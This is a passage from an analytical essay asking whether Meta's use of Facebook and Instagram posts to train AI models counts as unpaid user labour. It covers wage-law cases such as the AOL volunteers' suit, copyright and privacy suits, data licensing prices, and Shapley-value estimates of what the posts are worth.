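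| Posting a professional's portfolio | Yes: employment in her own business | Yes, though she hopes to earn from it | Yes | Yes, with high livelihood overlap |
| Writing a detailed how-to comment | Usually: volunteer work | Yes: free labour | Yes: pay might well bring more of them | Yes |
| Liking a post | No: nobody else can do it on your behalf | Yes for Fuchs, less clear for Terranova | Barely | Yes |
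| Moderating a group as a volunteer | Yes: volunteer work | Yes: much like AOL's chat hosts | Yes | Yes, and highly collaborative |
| Writing captions for pay | Yes: employment | Yes, but waged and so not free labour | Yes: a market already exists | Yes |

Several of these answers are judgement calls. The photographer's work on her portfolio counts as employment because she makes and publishes it for profit, but the business is her own, and the statistical definition doesn't imply that she works for Meta. Whether the law could treat any user as Meta's worker is a separate question.

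Suppose the how-to comment explains how to fix a boiler that keeps losing pressure. You could pay a heating engineer to write that, and it helps other households, so it fits the definition of volunteer work. Someone who writes it mainly because he enjoys arguing about boilers is harder to classify. Statisticians would record him as a volunteer only if he did at least an hour of volunteer work over about four weeks. Doing less would keep him out of the figures, but it would not affect whether explaining the repair is work.

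A like is the furthest from ordinary work. People who buy likes in bulk are paying to make their own posts look popular, so the trade doesn't show that someone can do another person's liking for them. Likes are still useful data, since Meta used them to help choose pictures for Emu, and for Li and colleagues that is enough to make liking labour.

Volunteer moderation is the clearest case of unpaid labour. A woman who spends her evenings removing spam and settling quarrels in a village Facebook group does something that companies also pay people to do. She does it for her neighbours, but Meta also gets a more pleasant service and perhaps cleaner text to train on.

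The definitions largely agree about moderators, captioners and professionals but disagree about birthday photos and likes. Everyday pictures and remarks probably make up most of what people post, so the general claim that Meta trains on unpaid labour relies on the broader definitions. Under the statistical definition, the claim is true of only some posts, and nobody has counted how many.

### Labour that ended before the training began

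Even a post that took real work raises a problem of timing. Suppose the boiler comment dates from 2014 and Meta trained a model on it ten years later. Its author finished his work in 2014 and did nothing during the training, so it seems that Meta used the product of his past activity and not his labour.

Statisticians would agree, since they count work in the period when people do it. Training a model in 2024 does not change the hours they count for 2014. Marx's theory gives a similar answer, which is a problem for Fuchs's argument. Marx called machines and materials "dead labour" because they embody work that people did earlier. In his theory, they pass on value they already have, and only living workers create new value. If posts are among the materials of training, Meta's engineers and annotators create the surplus value at that stage.

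Li and colleagues' definition avoids this problem because it has no time limit. A graduation photo from 2009 could become data labour in 2023, when it first became useful for training. Later events can change how we correctly describe an earlier one. For example, the soldiers of 1337 fought in the Hundred Years War, though none of them could have known it would be called that. But a claim for wages usually depends on what people were doing something for and what anyone had promised them, and later events can't change either.

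A better reply is that the objection would also rule out work that everybody accepts as work. The people who captioned Emu's fine-tuning images finished their captions before the model trained on them, just as bricklayers usually finish before anyone moves into the house. The captioners and the author of the boiler comment all wrote before Meta used their words, but the captioners wrote for Meta, at its request, while he wrote for people with faulty boilers.

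The gap matters because it often means the person had a different purpose. The 2013 resolution classifies work partly by the "intended destination" of what it produces, and nobody posting in 2014 intended to supply an image generator or a chatbot. This is less true of recent posts. Meta's summaries for Muse Image and Muse Spark give collection dates that run into 2026, by which time many users had heard about the training. People who know about it and keep posting are a little more like suppliers, although most are presumably still posting for their friends.

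People can also be paid long after they finish a piece of work. A songwriter may earn royalties on a song from 1985, and actors may be paid when a broadcaster repeats an old programme. The songwriter isn't working each time the radio plays her song, but if no one ever paid her, it would be natural to say she had worked for nothing. In the same way, "unpaid labour" can mean work that was never paid for, so the man who wrote the boiler comment can use the phrase without claiming he was working in 2024.

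This reply saves the complaint but changes its basis. Royalties depend on a contract or on rights over the finished work, not on effort alone. The boiler expert could ask for something closer to a fee for using his comment than a wage for writing it. Hesmondhalgh suspected in 2010 that intellectual property offered better grounds for criticising these companies than unpaid labour did, and training on old posts makes his suggestion more persuasive. A fee for use also wouldn't depend on whether the post had been work, so the owner of a birthday photo that took no effort could ask for one too.

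Users also have less bargaining power when their data stays useful for longer, because a company can keep using what they have already supplied. Li and colleagues point out that traffic reports go out of date quickly, while pictures can remain useful for training for years. If every Instagram user stopped posting tomorrow, Meta would still have their existing photos.

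## Whether the law treats users as workers

Even if explaining how to fix a boiler was work, the man who did it may not have had an employer. Wage laws mostly protect people who have one, so a user who wanted back pay from Meta would first have to show that she worked for the company. In four disputes, people asked for money for unpaid online activity, and only AOL's volunteers, who had shifts and timecards, received any.

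### Employees and volunteers

The main American wage law, the Fair Labor Standards Act (FLSA) of 1938, defines "employ" to include "to suffer or permit to work". The phrase came from state child labour laws, under which factory owners could not excuse themselves by saying they had never hired the children on their premises. It also protects a clerk who works late unasked, if her manager sees her and lets her continue.

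Read literally, the phrase might cover Instagram users, since Meta certainly permits people to post. But courts look at what they call economic reality, which means how far someone actually depends on a business for work, whatever the contract calls them. They usually consider:

- how much the company controls the work
- how permanent the relationship is
- how much skill and initiative the work takes
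- what each side has invested
- whether the worker can make a profit or loss through her own decisions
- how central the work is to the business.

The last factor would favour users, because Instagram depends on their posts. But courts use this list mainly to tell employees from independent contractors, both of whom are paid. When people are unpaid, a court first has to decide whether they are working for the company at all, and then whether they are volunteers.

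The Supreme Court's rule on volunteers comes from two cases. In 1947 it held that trainee railway brakemen on a short unpaid course were not employees, because they were there for their own benefit. In 1985 it held that followers of a religious foundation who staffed its businesses were employees, although they insisted that they were volunteers. The Court reasoned that they depended on the food, clothing and shelter the foundation provided and expected these in exchange for their work. It also worried that if it accepted such claims of volunteering, employers could pressure people into making them.

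The Act therefore doesn't cover someone who works "without promise or expectation of compensation", purely for her own purposes or pleasure. But someone called a volunteer can still be an employee. Overtime Law Blog describes a case in which a federal appeals court held that "volunteer" firefighters were employees because their city paid them a substantial hourly wage for each call they answered.

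British courts start from the contract. In *Ready Mixed Concrete*, a 1968 case about a lorry driver, the judge set three conditions for a contract of employment. The person must agree to do the work themselves for pay, they must accept enough control by the employer, and the other terms must be consistent with employment. Instagram users have a contract with Meta, but they don't promise to post anything and Meta doesn't promise to pay them, so a British user would fail on the first condition. An American user could at least argue about the word "permit". The British minimum wage also covers a wider group called workers, but they too need a contract to do work personally.

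### Four disputes over unpaid activity online

AOL's volunteers, whom Terranova had discussed, were called community leaders and looked after chat rooms, message boards and download libraries. According to *Aol Case*, from the Harvard course Technologies of Politics and Control, they had three months of training, filed timecards for their shifts and had to work at least four hours a week. In return, AOL gave them free access to its service. PLANSPONSOR's *DOL Will Sit Out AOL Case* reports that this seemed a fair exchange when unlimited access was unusual, but that some volunteers began to complain as access charges fell.

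In 1999 two former AOL volunteers sued the company under the Fair Labor Standards Act on behalf of an estimated 10,000 volunteers. Their lawyer, Leon Greenberg, argued that the law lets people volunteer for a charity but not for a business. InternetNews' *AOL Volunteers Sue For Back Wages* reports his estimate that AOL could owe as much as $20 million. The Department of Labor stayed out of the dispute, and AOL eventually settled for $15 million, according to a complaint that one of the volunteers later filed against another company, quoted by Courthouse News. Split equally among 10,000 people, that would be $1,500 each before legal costs. Because AOL settled, no court gave a final ruling on whether the volunteers had been employees.

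AOL was also the defendant in the second dispute. In 2011 it bought the Huffington Post, a news site that published many unpaid bloggers, for about $315 million. Jonathan Tasini and other bloggers sought at least $105 million of this, the Associated Press (2012) reported. According to Midpage's *Tasini v. AOL, Inc* (2012), they argued that AOL and the site had unjustly enriched themselves and had broken a New York consumer law by withholding figures on how many people read the bloggers' posts. They didn't claim to be employees. In *Lawsuit From Huffington Post Unpaid Contributors Gets the Boot*, the lawyer Balasubramani (2012) was disappointed not to see a discussion of the law on unpaid internships.

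Judge John Koeltl dismissed the case. The site had said from the start that it wouldn't pay, and the bloggers could have taken their work elsewhere. In a passage quoted by The Unruly of Law (2012), he wrote that they had repeatedly accepted the same bargain "with eyes wide open". On appeal, the bloggers argued that the site had duped them into supporting liberal causes when it was really preparing to sell itself to a large media company. According to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the appeal judges said this argument had no basis in the bloggers' complaint.

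Some Yelp reviewers have claimed wages from the company. Niland (2013), in *Yelp Customer Reviewers Sue to be Paid like Regular Employees*, reports their allegation that Yelp paid some writers while encouraging others to work for "liquor, food, badges, trinkets, and titles". In a later complaint, three reviewers said Yelp had hired them, directed their writing and controlled their schedules, and two said it had fired them. Judge Richard Seeborg dismissed that complaint in *Lily Jeung et al v. Yelp Inc* (2015). He inferred that "hired" meant they had opened accounts, as any member of the public could, and that "fired" meant Yelp had closed those accounts. He thought the reviewers were at most volunteers.

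Seeborg also wrote that the reviewers weren't necessarily performing a service for Yelp just because it made an advertising profit from their reviews. This reasoning is the main obstacle to using Greenberg's argument on behalf of Instagram users. A ban on volunteering for businesses helps only people who are working for the business, and a court could easily decide that someone who reviews a restaurant is writing for other diners.

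The reCAPTCHA case most resembles AI training, because Google didn't tell people what their answers were for. A Massachusetts woman, Rojas-Lozano, had to type two distorted words to open a Gmail account in 2014. One word checked that she was human. The other, according to her complaint, came from a scanned text and was one Google's software couldn't read, so Google showed it to several people until their answers agreed. Google used the results for its own products and for paying customers such as the New York Times. She said Google was extracting free labour, but she sued under consumer law and for unjust enrichment, and didn't claim to be an employee.

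Magistrate Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley dismissed the case in *Rojas-Lozano v. Google, Inc* (2016). She reasoned that Google's profit did not mean the woman had lost anything, and that no reasonable consumer would expect payment for a few seconds of typing. The woman had relied on a California policy that "people should be paid for work they perform", but Corley found no law that extended it to someone with no employer. Corley also noted that the woman had never said she would have refused to solve the puzzle if she had known its purpose, and the woman's lawyer admitted at the hearing that he hadn't asked her.

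Corley's point about the few seconds is fair for one person solving one puzzle, but it doesn't address the scale. If ten million people each spent three seconds a day on a second word, they would do more than 8,000 hours of transcription a day that Google would otherwise have to pay for, yet none of them would have a claim worth bringing. Likes on Instagram raise the same problem.

### What set the AOL volunteers apart

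Only the AOL volunteers and the Yelp reviewers claimed wages. The AOL case ended in a settlement, and the Yelp case produced an order about a weak complaint. The two cases provide little legal authority, but their facts differ enough to suggest what a court would look for.

AOL trained its volunteers, required a minimum number of hours and recorded when they worked. Yelp's reviewers could write when they liked or not at all, and the Huffington Post's bloggers could take their articles to another site. Google required people to solve its puzzles, but only for a few seconds, to get something they wanted. A required task is therefore not enough to make someone a worker without some continuing commitment.

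AOL's volunteers got free access in return for volunteering, while other customers paid, so the access looked like wages in another form. Instagram is free even to people who never post, so its users can't easily argue that Meta pays them with the service.

An American court would almost certainly reject an ordinary Instagram user's claim to be an employee, because her case lacks the facts that helped the AOL volunteers. Nobody at Meta asks her for a photo, sets a deadline for it or checks how long it took. The app may send her reminders to post, and its ranking system may favour people who post often, but she can ignore both. Meta can close her account if she breaks its rules, but Seeborg didn't treat closing an account as dismissal from a job. She also never expected to be paid.

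Moderators of village Facebook groups have a better case because their work is regular. But a group's founder or other moderators usually choose them, and together they decide who does what. They would look much more like AOL community leaders if Meta trained them, scheduled their shifts and asked for timesheets.

Small online tasks can be the subject of a serious wage claim. In *Otey et al v. Crowdflower, Inc. et al* (2015), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes a minimum wage claim by people who did such tasks for CrowdFlower. The court had already let them notify other workers so that those workers could join the case. CrowdFlower had offered them the work. Meta also offered work to its annotators, but not to the people who posted the photos.

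Winning a wage claim wouldn't be worth much to most users. At the federal minimum of $7.25 an hour, a user who spent two minutes taking and posting a photo would earn about 24 cents. The time limit for FLSA claims is two years, or three if the employer broke the law wilfully, so the user who posted the boiler comment in 2014 would get nothing for it. Because wage law bases pay on time worked, the amount owed for a photo would be the same whether or not Meta had used it.

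### Unjust enrichment

Users can claim unjust enrichment without being employees. In New York, they must show that the company benefited at their expense and that fairness requires it to return the benefit.

The owner of the beach photo would struggle to show that Meta had benefited at her expense, because she still has the photo and lost no sale. Meta's licence is a bigger problem for her, because courts generally won't find an implied contract when an express one already covers the matter. Under the licence, she agreed to let Meta use her posts without paying royalties, so she would have to persuade the court that it doesn't cover training.

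If an Instagram user sued Meta, her best argument would be that she didn't know it would train AI on her posts. Tasini's fellow bloggers knew they were writing for a commercial site that wouldn't pay them, but Meta disclosed its training only after users had posted. The appeal court didn't decide whether a hidden purpose would have helped the bloggers, because they hadn't alleged one in their complaint. In the reCAPTCHA case, a hidden purpose wasn't enough without evidence that the woman who sued would have acted differently. Some Instagram users could offer that evidence. For example, someone who made her account private the week after Meta's disclosure could plausibly say she would have done so earlier if Meta had told her.

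An outside company that scrapes the photo can't rely on Instagram's licence unless Meta has passed those rights on. But a user who sues the scraper for unjust enrichment faces another obstacle, because federal copyright law overrides many state-law claims that are really about copying. Three authors included unjust enrichment in a suit against Meta over its first LLaMA model, according to Knowing Machines' *Chabon v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. In the closely related *Kadrey* case, Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed every claim Meta challenged, leaving only the claim that it had infringed copyright by copying books for training, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta, 2023* (2026). The licence is therefore the main difficulty in suing Meta, but against a scraper, copyright is usually a better route than unjust enrichment.

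### Copyright in users' posts

A person who takes a photo usually owns the copyright in it from that moment. The boiler comment is probably long enough to qualify for copyright too, but "needed this" is too short, and a like doesn't qualify either. Copyright therefore covers only part of what Li and colleagues call data labour.

For a claim against Meta, the licence is again the first problem, because it permits copying. Outsiders have no such permission. In 2010 the photographer Daniel Morel posted pictures of the Haiti earthquake through Twitter, and the news agency AFP distributed them without his agreement. AFP argued that Twitter's terms allowed this, but a federal judge disagreed. In 2013 a jury ordered AFP and the picture agency Getty Images to pay Morel about $1.2 million.

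Morel's case was about selling whole photographs, so it doesn't show that training on them is unlawful. An AI developer can still argue fair use. In June 2025 Chhabria accepted Meta's fair use defence in *Kadrey* because the plaintiffs had offered no meaningful evidence that AI-generated books would dilute the market for theirs (quoted in Sookman, 2025). He warned that the ruling affected only the 13 authors in the case (quoted in O'Brien and Ortutay, Associated Press). A stock photographer might be able to supply comparable evidence, since image generators compete with her, but the owner of the beach photo probably couldn't, because she was never going to sell it.

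Another obstacle is that Americans normally have to register a work before they can sue over copying, and hardly anyone registers holiday photos. Three YouTubers who sued Meta in early 2026 pointed out that most YouTube videos aren't registered, and they sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act instead. MLex's *Meta faces US accusations of illegally scraping YouTube videos to train AI* (2026) reports their allegation that Meta broke the Act by getting around YouTube's technical protections to collect videos for training.

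The same Act forbids the intentional removal of copyright information, such as an author's name. Austin Beaulier, an artist who publishes 3D models on sites such as Sketchfab, accused Meta of doing this when it prepared his work for training. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in August 2026, according to MLex's *Meta wins dismissal of AI training copyright suit* (2026). Loeb & Loeb's *Beaulier v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) explains that Meta had converted all the files by a uniform process, and that this didn't show an intent to remove anything. Breyer allowed Beaulier to try again. In both suits, the work was posted on platforms Meta doesn't run, so Meta can't rely on its own terms of service.

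In June 2025 Reddit sued the AI developer Anthropic, alleging that it had scraped Reddit users' posts for training. One of Reddit's claims was unjust enrichment. The people who wrote the posts would have no automatic right to a share of any money Reddit wins on that claim.

### Suits by users against their own platform

Few users have sued the platforms they post on over AI training. In January 2025 a LinkedIn customer sued the company, accusing it of training AI on private messages, but dropped the case within two weeks. AI CERTs reports that the Dutch foundation SOMI has brought a claim in Germany on behalf of Facebook and Instagram users, but the claim appears to concern data protection rather than pay.

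The most direct challenge is a proposed class action that residents of Illinois and California filed against Meta in Chicago on 4 September 2026. Wexler Boley & Elgersma (2026), the plaintiffs' law firm, says that Meta used people's Facebook and Instagram images to train Emu and Muse Image. The plaintiffs also say that Meta used the images to develop NameTag, a facial recognition system for its smart glasses. Law360 reported that Meta has asked the court to dismiss what appears to be this case, and no ruling had been reported as of early December.

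The plaintiffs want damages for the use of their faces, not wages for their photos. They rely on Illinois' biometric privacy law, and on California's right to privacy and its right of publicity, which lets people control commercial use of their likeness. Corley had drawn the same distinction in the reCAPTCHA case. She noted that Facebook users who objected to appearing in advertisements had been able to sue because California law gives a person's identity commercial value, while no law did that for a few seconds of typing.

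Under Illinois law, people also don't have to prove what their data was worth. The law sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, and Facebook paid $650 million in 2021 to settle an earlier case there about face recognition in photos. But these sums don't depend on who made the picture. Someone who had posted a thousand landscapes would have no claim, but the sister in the beach photo might have one if she lived in Illinois, even though she posted nothing.

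## What the posts are worth

People who say users should be paid for training data seldom name a sum. AI developers buy material much like public posts, and the prices they pay give some guide to what the posts are worth. Most of the money seems to go to the companies that hold the material, with little going to the people who made it.

### Reddit's income from its users' posts

Reddit, a discussion forum site, is the best-documented seller because as a listed company it has to publish accounts. In February 2024 it agreed to let Google train AI on its users' posts for a reported $60 million a year. 404 Media found in Reddit's share sale filing that it had already signed data licensing contracts worth at least $203 million over two to three years. According to The Information, Reddit expected more than $66 million from such deals in 2024, about 6% of its projected revenue. It then signed another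 deal with OpenAI.

The $60 million wasn't purely a price for training. Hamilton's Associated Press article *Reddit strikes $60 million deal allowing Google to train AI models* reported that Google could also use the posts to improve its search engine, and that Reddit would get access to Google's AI models.

Reddit reported $140 million in "other revenue" for 2025, out of $2.2 billion in total. PPC Land describes this category as mainly data licensing. Rijo (2026) reported in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* that it reached $48 million in the third quarter of 2026, but that was still only about 5% of the quarter's revenue.

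This money goes to Reddit, and no reported term of the deals gives a share to the people who wrote the posts. If Reddit had split all of its other revenue for 2025 equally among the about 50.7 million people a day who used the site while logged in at the end of that year, each would have received $2.76.

Reddit's deal with Google is due to end soon. Bloomberg's *Reddit in Talks to Strike Next AI Content Pact With Google* (2025) described early talks in which Reddit hoped to get more for its data. By July 2026 Reddit executives had discussed cutting Google off, according to a Wall Street Journal report that sent Reddit's shares down 9% (Quartz, 2026). Google's AI summaries answer people's questions without sending them to Reddit, where they would see advertisements. The Next Web's *Reddit may cut Google off from its content* says Reddit reportedly wants the next deal priced by usage instead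 of a flat fee. That would tie the price more closely to how useful the posts are, but the money would still go to Reddit.

Reddit is also making its posts harder to get without paying. MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026) reports that in March 2027 Reddit will close its older public data interface, which lets outside software read posts in bulk.

### What developers pay for photos

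The most detailed prices for photos come from Reuters' *Inside Big Tech’s underground race to buy AI training data* (2024), which drew on interviews with more than 30 people who knew about AI data deals.

| Seller | Price | Status in April 2024 | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freepik, a stock image library | 2 to 4 cents an image | Signed with two large technology companies | Freepik |
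| Photobucket, an old photo-hosting site | 5 cents to $1 a photo | Under discussion | Photobucket |
| Defined.ai, a data dealer | $1 to $2 an image | Going rate, according to its chief executive | Defined.ai, which shares it with its suppliers |
| Shutterstock, a stock image library | $25 million to $50 million a deal at first | Signed with several large technology companies | Shutterstock, which pays its contributors a share through a fund |

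Photobucket's price range is the least reliable, since it is based only on what the chief executive had discussed with possible buyers. The company held 13 billon photos and videos, many of them from the Myspace era. In October 2023 it had changed its terms to give itself an "unrestricted right" to sell any of its users' uploads for AI training.

Defined.ai prefers to get social media photos from the influencers who made them and avoids buying from platforms like Photobucket. One of its suppliers, a Brazilian businessman, told Reuters that he pays the owners of the material about 20% to 30% of each deal.

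Meta was one of Shutterstock's customers. A person familiar with the arrangements said that Meta, Google, Amazon and Apple all struck deals with Shutterstock in the months after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Meta was therefore paying for stock pictures at around the time it was building Emu, but it paid its users nothing for theirs.

A picture can be useful and still sell for a low price. A lawyer who advised sellers told Reuters that buyers wanted private collections "not available to be scraped". *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) gives the economic reason for the low price. Competition pushes prices towards the cost of supplying one more unit, and one more copy of a photo or a paragraph costs almost nothing. Most of the value then goes to whoever can gather and process information on a large scale.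 Meta already had the beach photo on its servers, so it didn't need to buy a copy.

### Pricing 1.1 billion photos two ways

Meta trained Emu on 1.1 billion images. One can estimate their value from what a buyer might have paid to license them or from the time people spent making them.

Both calculations assume that every image was a user's photo, which Meta has never confirmed. Both also divide the total equally among the roughly 3.05 billion people who used Facebook each month in September 2023. Each method then needs assumptions of its own:

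- **Licence price.** Buyers would have paid Photobucket's rates from 2024 for a model built in 2023, with no discount for a huge order, and the whole price would have gone to users.
- **Wage.** Each photo took one minute to take and post, and the time was worth $7.25 an hour, the American federal minimum wage.

| Method | Calculation | Total | Per Facebook user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence price, low | 1.1 billion × $0.05 | $55 million | 1.8 cents |
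| Licence price, high | 1.1 billion × $1 | $1.1 billion | 36 cents |
| Wage | 1.1 billion ÷ 60 × $7.25 | About $133 million | 4.4 cents |

At the rate Freepik had agreed to, the licences would have cost $22 million to $44 million, or about a cent per user. Even the highest figure in the table is less than 1% of Meta's 2023 revenue, which was about $135 billion.

The sums per user are tiny partly because the totals are divided among all account holders, most of whom probably had no photo in the dataset. If the images came from 110 million people with ten pictures each, the licence price would be between 50 cents and $10 a person, and the wage would be $1.21 a person.

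The wage method's estimate depends heavily on how long a post took to make. By this method, a photo that took two seconds is worth less than half a cent, one that took a minute is worth about 12 cents, and one that took ten hours is worth $72.50.

### The cost of paying people to write training text

For text, the same kind of calculation gives far larger totals. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to hire people to write the training data of 64 language models, released between 2016 and 2024, from scratch. They aimed low on purpose. Their imaginary writers produce 30 words a minute, which is a slow typing speed but leaves almost no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That makes

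$3.85 ÷ (30 × 60) = about $0.0021 a word,

or $2.1 billion for a trillion words. A 70,000-word novel would cost $150.

Even so, the text would have cost more than the training for every model they studied. They put it at 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training, which they counted as hardware, energy and, where they could estimate it, engineers' pay. The multiple was 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. The second figure is well above their headline range, probably because DeepSeek trained the model so cheaply. The multiple rises whenever a developer finds a cheaper way to train, even if the text stays the same.

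Kandpal and Raffel then looked at whether ten AI companies could afford to pay. For eight of them, the training text for one recent model would have cost more than a tenth of the company's annual revenue, and for three, more than all of it.

These figures are good evidence of how much human effort goes into a language model, but much less convincing as an estimate of what developers owe. They measure replacement cost, the cost of producing the same amount of text again, and a developer who had to pay that much would use less text. Some of the writers, such as journalists and marketing copywriters, have already been paid. Many developers also train on the same web pages, so charging each of them the full cost of writing those pages would count that cost more than once.

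Kandpal and Raffel say their method almost certainly underestimates the market value of text. Its estimates must be far too low for careful writing, since it values the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, and the publisher spent $32 million on the fifteenth edition. But Defined.ai's chief executive told Reuters that the going rate for text was a tenth of a cent a word, about half of what Kandpal and Raffel assume. At 300 words, the comment about the boiler would earn its author 64 cents by their method and 30 cents at Defined.ai's rate. Licensing existing text is cheaper than commissioning new text, because the seller can license the same text to other buyers.

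### The value of volunteer moderation

Moderators of online groups have a better claim than most users to be doing unpaid work. In *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work*, Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022) measured some of their hours using logs from 126 Reddit forums, which record moderator actions such as removing a comment or banning a user. They estimated how long each action took from the gap since the moderator's previous one, leaving out gaps of more than a minute. They used a statistical model to extend the results to the roughly 21,500 active moderators on Reddit.

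They found that these moderators worked at least 466 hours a day in 2020. American freelancers who do similar work typically asked for $20 an hour, which gives

466 × 365 × $20 = about $3.4 million a year.

That was 2.8% of Reddit's revenue in 2019. The work would have cost $1 million at the typical rate in the Philippines, where Facebook and YouTube employ many of their moderators, and $4.4 million at the average American rate, which a few expensive freelancers pull up.

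The $3.4 million comes to about $158 a year for each active moderator, but the busiest tenth of moderators in the sample did 68% of the work. The total is a minimum, because the logs don't record the time moderators spend answering messages or discussing difficult cases. *The Gray Area* (2026), a paper on disagreements between Reddit's moderators, still cites this figure, although Reddit's revenue has grown about eighteenfold since 2019 and the workload has presumably changed too.

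Li, Hecht and Chancellor measured what it would cost to hire other people for the same hours. Reddit might lose much more if all its moderators stopped. In 2015 they closed thousands of forums to the public to protest poor support, which blocked much of the site's traffic. If a single moderator quits, though, the others can usually cover for her.

### Marginal value and Shapley value

The same difference between one person and everyone applies to training data, and it greatly affects what a fair share would be. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal each have a collection of lighthouse photos. A developer can train a model worth $90 on any two collections. A model trained on only one is worth nothing, and adding the third to the other two doesn't increase the model's value.

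A contribution's marginal value is how much worse the model would be if you removed that contribution and kept all the others. Without Ana's photos, the developer still has Ben's and Cal's, and the model is still worth $90. So Ana's marginal value is

$90 − $90 = $0,

and the same is true of Ben and Cal.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a different measure in 1953. If the photographers joined one at a time, each would add some amount to the model's value. A photographer's Shapley value is the average of that amount over every possible order of joining.

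| Order of joining | Ana adds | Ben adds | Cal adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cal | $0 | $90 | $0 |
| Ana, Cal, Ben | $0 | $0 | $90 |
| Ben, Ana, Cal | $90 | $0 | $0 |
| Ben, Cal, Ana | $0 | $0 | $90 |
| Cal, Ana, Ben | $90 | $0 | $0 |
| Cal, Ben, Ana | $0 | $90 | $0 |
| **Average** | **$30** | **$30** | **$30** |

The photographer who comes second adds the whole $90, and each photographer comes second in two of the six orders, so each one's Shapley value is (2 × $90) ÷ 6 = $30.

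If the developer pays each photographer their marginal value, it pays nothing and keeps $90, although it would have no model if all three had refused. If it pays Shapley values, it pays out the full $90. The developer can correctly tell Ana, Ben or Cal individually that their photos made no difference, but it can't say that about all three sets of photos together.

Paying the photographers the full $90 isn't obviously fair either, because it leaves nothing for the developer, who supplied the computers and engineers. If the developer is counted as a fourth contributor, without whom there is no model, the Shapley values are $45 for the developer and $15 for each photographer.

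The developer's share grows when more of the photos are interchangeable. If any *k* of *n* photographers are enough, the Shapley values give the photographers a combined share of

*k* ÷ (*n* + 1),

and the developer gets the rest. Meta fine-tuned Emu on 2,000 pictures, and a random 100 of them produced most of the improvement. If any 100 had been enough for all of it, the owners of the 2,000 pictures would together be due about 5% of what the improvement was worth. Real models improve gradually instead of suddenly becoming useful at the hundredth picture, so this is only a rough guide. But it does mean that even the more generous measure gives people little for ordinary beach photos when there are millions of others.

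If buyers and sellers bargained freely, the price would probably end up closer to marginal value. If Ana asks for $30, Cal can offer his photos for $20, and Ana can then ask for $10. The developer needs only two of the three, so no seller can hold out for long, and the price falls towards zero. If all three sold their photos together, they could refuse to sell for less than a good part of the $90.

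Someone with rare material is in a stronger bargaining position. If Ana had the only photos of a lighthouse that has since fallen into the sea, the developer couldn't replace them with Ben's or Cal's. Her photos would have a marginal value above zero, and she could charge for them on her own.

Working out either measure for a real model is very difficult. To find one photo's marginal value exactly, a developer would have to retrain the model without it. Shapley values also require the worth of every possible combination of contributors. Three photographers make eight combinations, counting the empty one, and thirty make more than a billion. Researchers have developed approximations, but according to Kandpal and Raffel, many are still impractical for large language models. Methods that need less computation compare a model's output with the texts it most resembles, but Kandpal and Raffel doubt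 that these are accurate enough to decide anyone's pay.

### What people get from free services

Users also get something from Meta, and economists have tried to put a value on it. In 2016 and 2017, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked American Facebook users whether they would give up the service for a month for a given sum, which varied from person to person. To encourage honest answers, the researchers said they would carry out the choices of about one in every 200 people, who would be paid only if they stayed off Facebook. Their paper, "Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being" (2019), reports that the median user wanted about $48 in 2016 and about $38 in 2017 to give up Facebook for a month.

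At $38 a month, a year of Facebook is worth about $456 to that user, more than a thousand times the highest sum per user for Emu's photos. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since one covers a year of service and the other a single model. But if free service counts as payment for training, most users would receive far more than Meta owed them, even if it owed them for dozens of models.

The value varies a lot between services. In a smaller experiment with Dutch students, the same researchers found that the median student wanted more than €500 to go without WhatsApp for a month, about €97 for Facebook and less than €7 for Instagram.

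Meta provides only part of this value. Without Facebook, people would most miss hearing from their friends, who write the posts. Users supply nearly everything on Meta's site, so dividing the $38 between Meta and its users raises the same problem as dividing the $90 between a developer and three photographers.

Some of the $38 may also reflect habit. In "The Welfare Effects of Social Media" (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues reported that Americans they paid to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections became slightly happier and used Facebook less afterwards.

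People may also want a lot of money to leave because everyone else is staying. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues tested this with American college students in "When Product Markets Become Collective Traps" (2023). On average, the students who used Instagram wanted $47 to give it up for four weeks if the other students kept using it, but would have paid $10 for everyone, themselves included, to give it up. Much of the $47 was therefore compensation for being left out, which makes it a poor measure of whether Instagram made those students' lives better.

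## Whether the use is exploitation

Users can value Instagram highly and still say that Meta exploits them. Most philosophers use "exploit" to mean taking unfair advantage of someone, which can happen even when the victim gains from the deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) discusses a hiker, lost in the desert, who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. The sale leaves her better off than if the seller had walked past, but worse off than if he had charged a fair price.

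The charge against Meta needs five premises:

1. Posting on social media is productive activity.
2. Meta benefits from this activity, because the posts improve its AI models.
3. Users receive nothing for this use of their posts.
4. They did not agree to it.
5. Anyone who benefits in this way from other people's productive activity takes unfair advantage of them.

Therefore, Meta exploits its users.

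The conclusion follows from the premises, but there is a serious objection to each of them.

### People posted for their own reasons

The owner of the beach photo posted it for her friends to see, not to supply training data, and Meta didn't ask her for it. Kim and Vincent, in *Are We Horses?* (2026), ask whether users of digital platforms are more like workers who help create value or like horses that leave manure behind. They favour the comparison with workers, though they call scrolling and clicking only a "thin" form of labour.

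Many paid workers also have their own reasons for what they do, and enjoying an activity doesn't cancel a claim to payment for it. A hotel pianist who would play all evening for pleasure is still owed her fee. But the hotel asked her to play and promised to pay, so her example doesn't explain how a claim to payment arises without a request or a promise.

Jonker (2025), in *Is Data Labor?*, compares two people playing the same video game when their families call them to dinner. An investment analyst playing to relax can't reasonably say she is busy, but a professional player practising a move can. Jonker concludes that when we call something work, we are partly saying that it deserves priority and reward, and that most data contributions don't qualify. He still thinks regulators should treat data like labour because users' bargaining position is similar to workers'. Nearly everyone online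 hands over data, a platform is hardly affected when one person leaves, and its terms let it find new uses for the data later.

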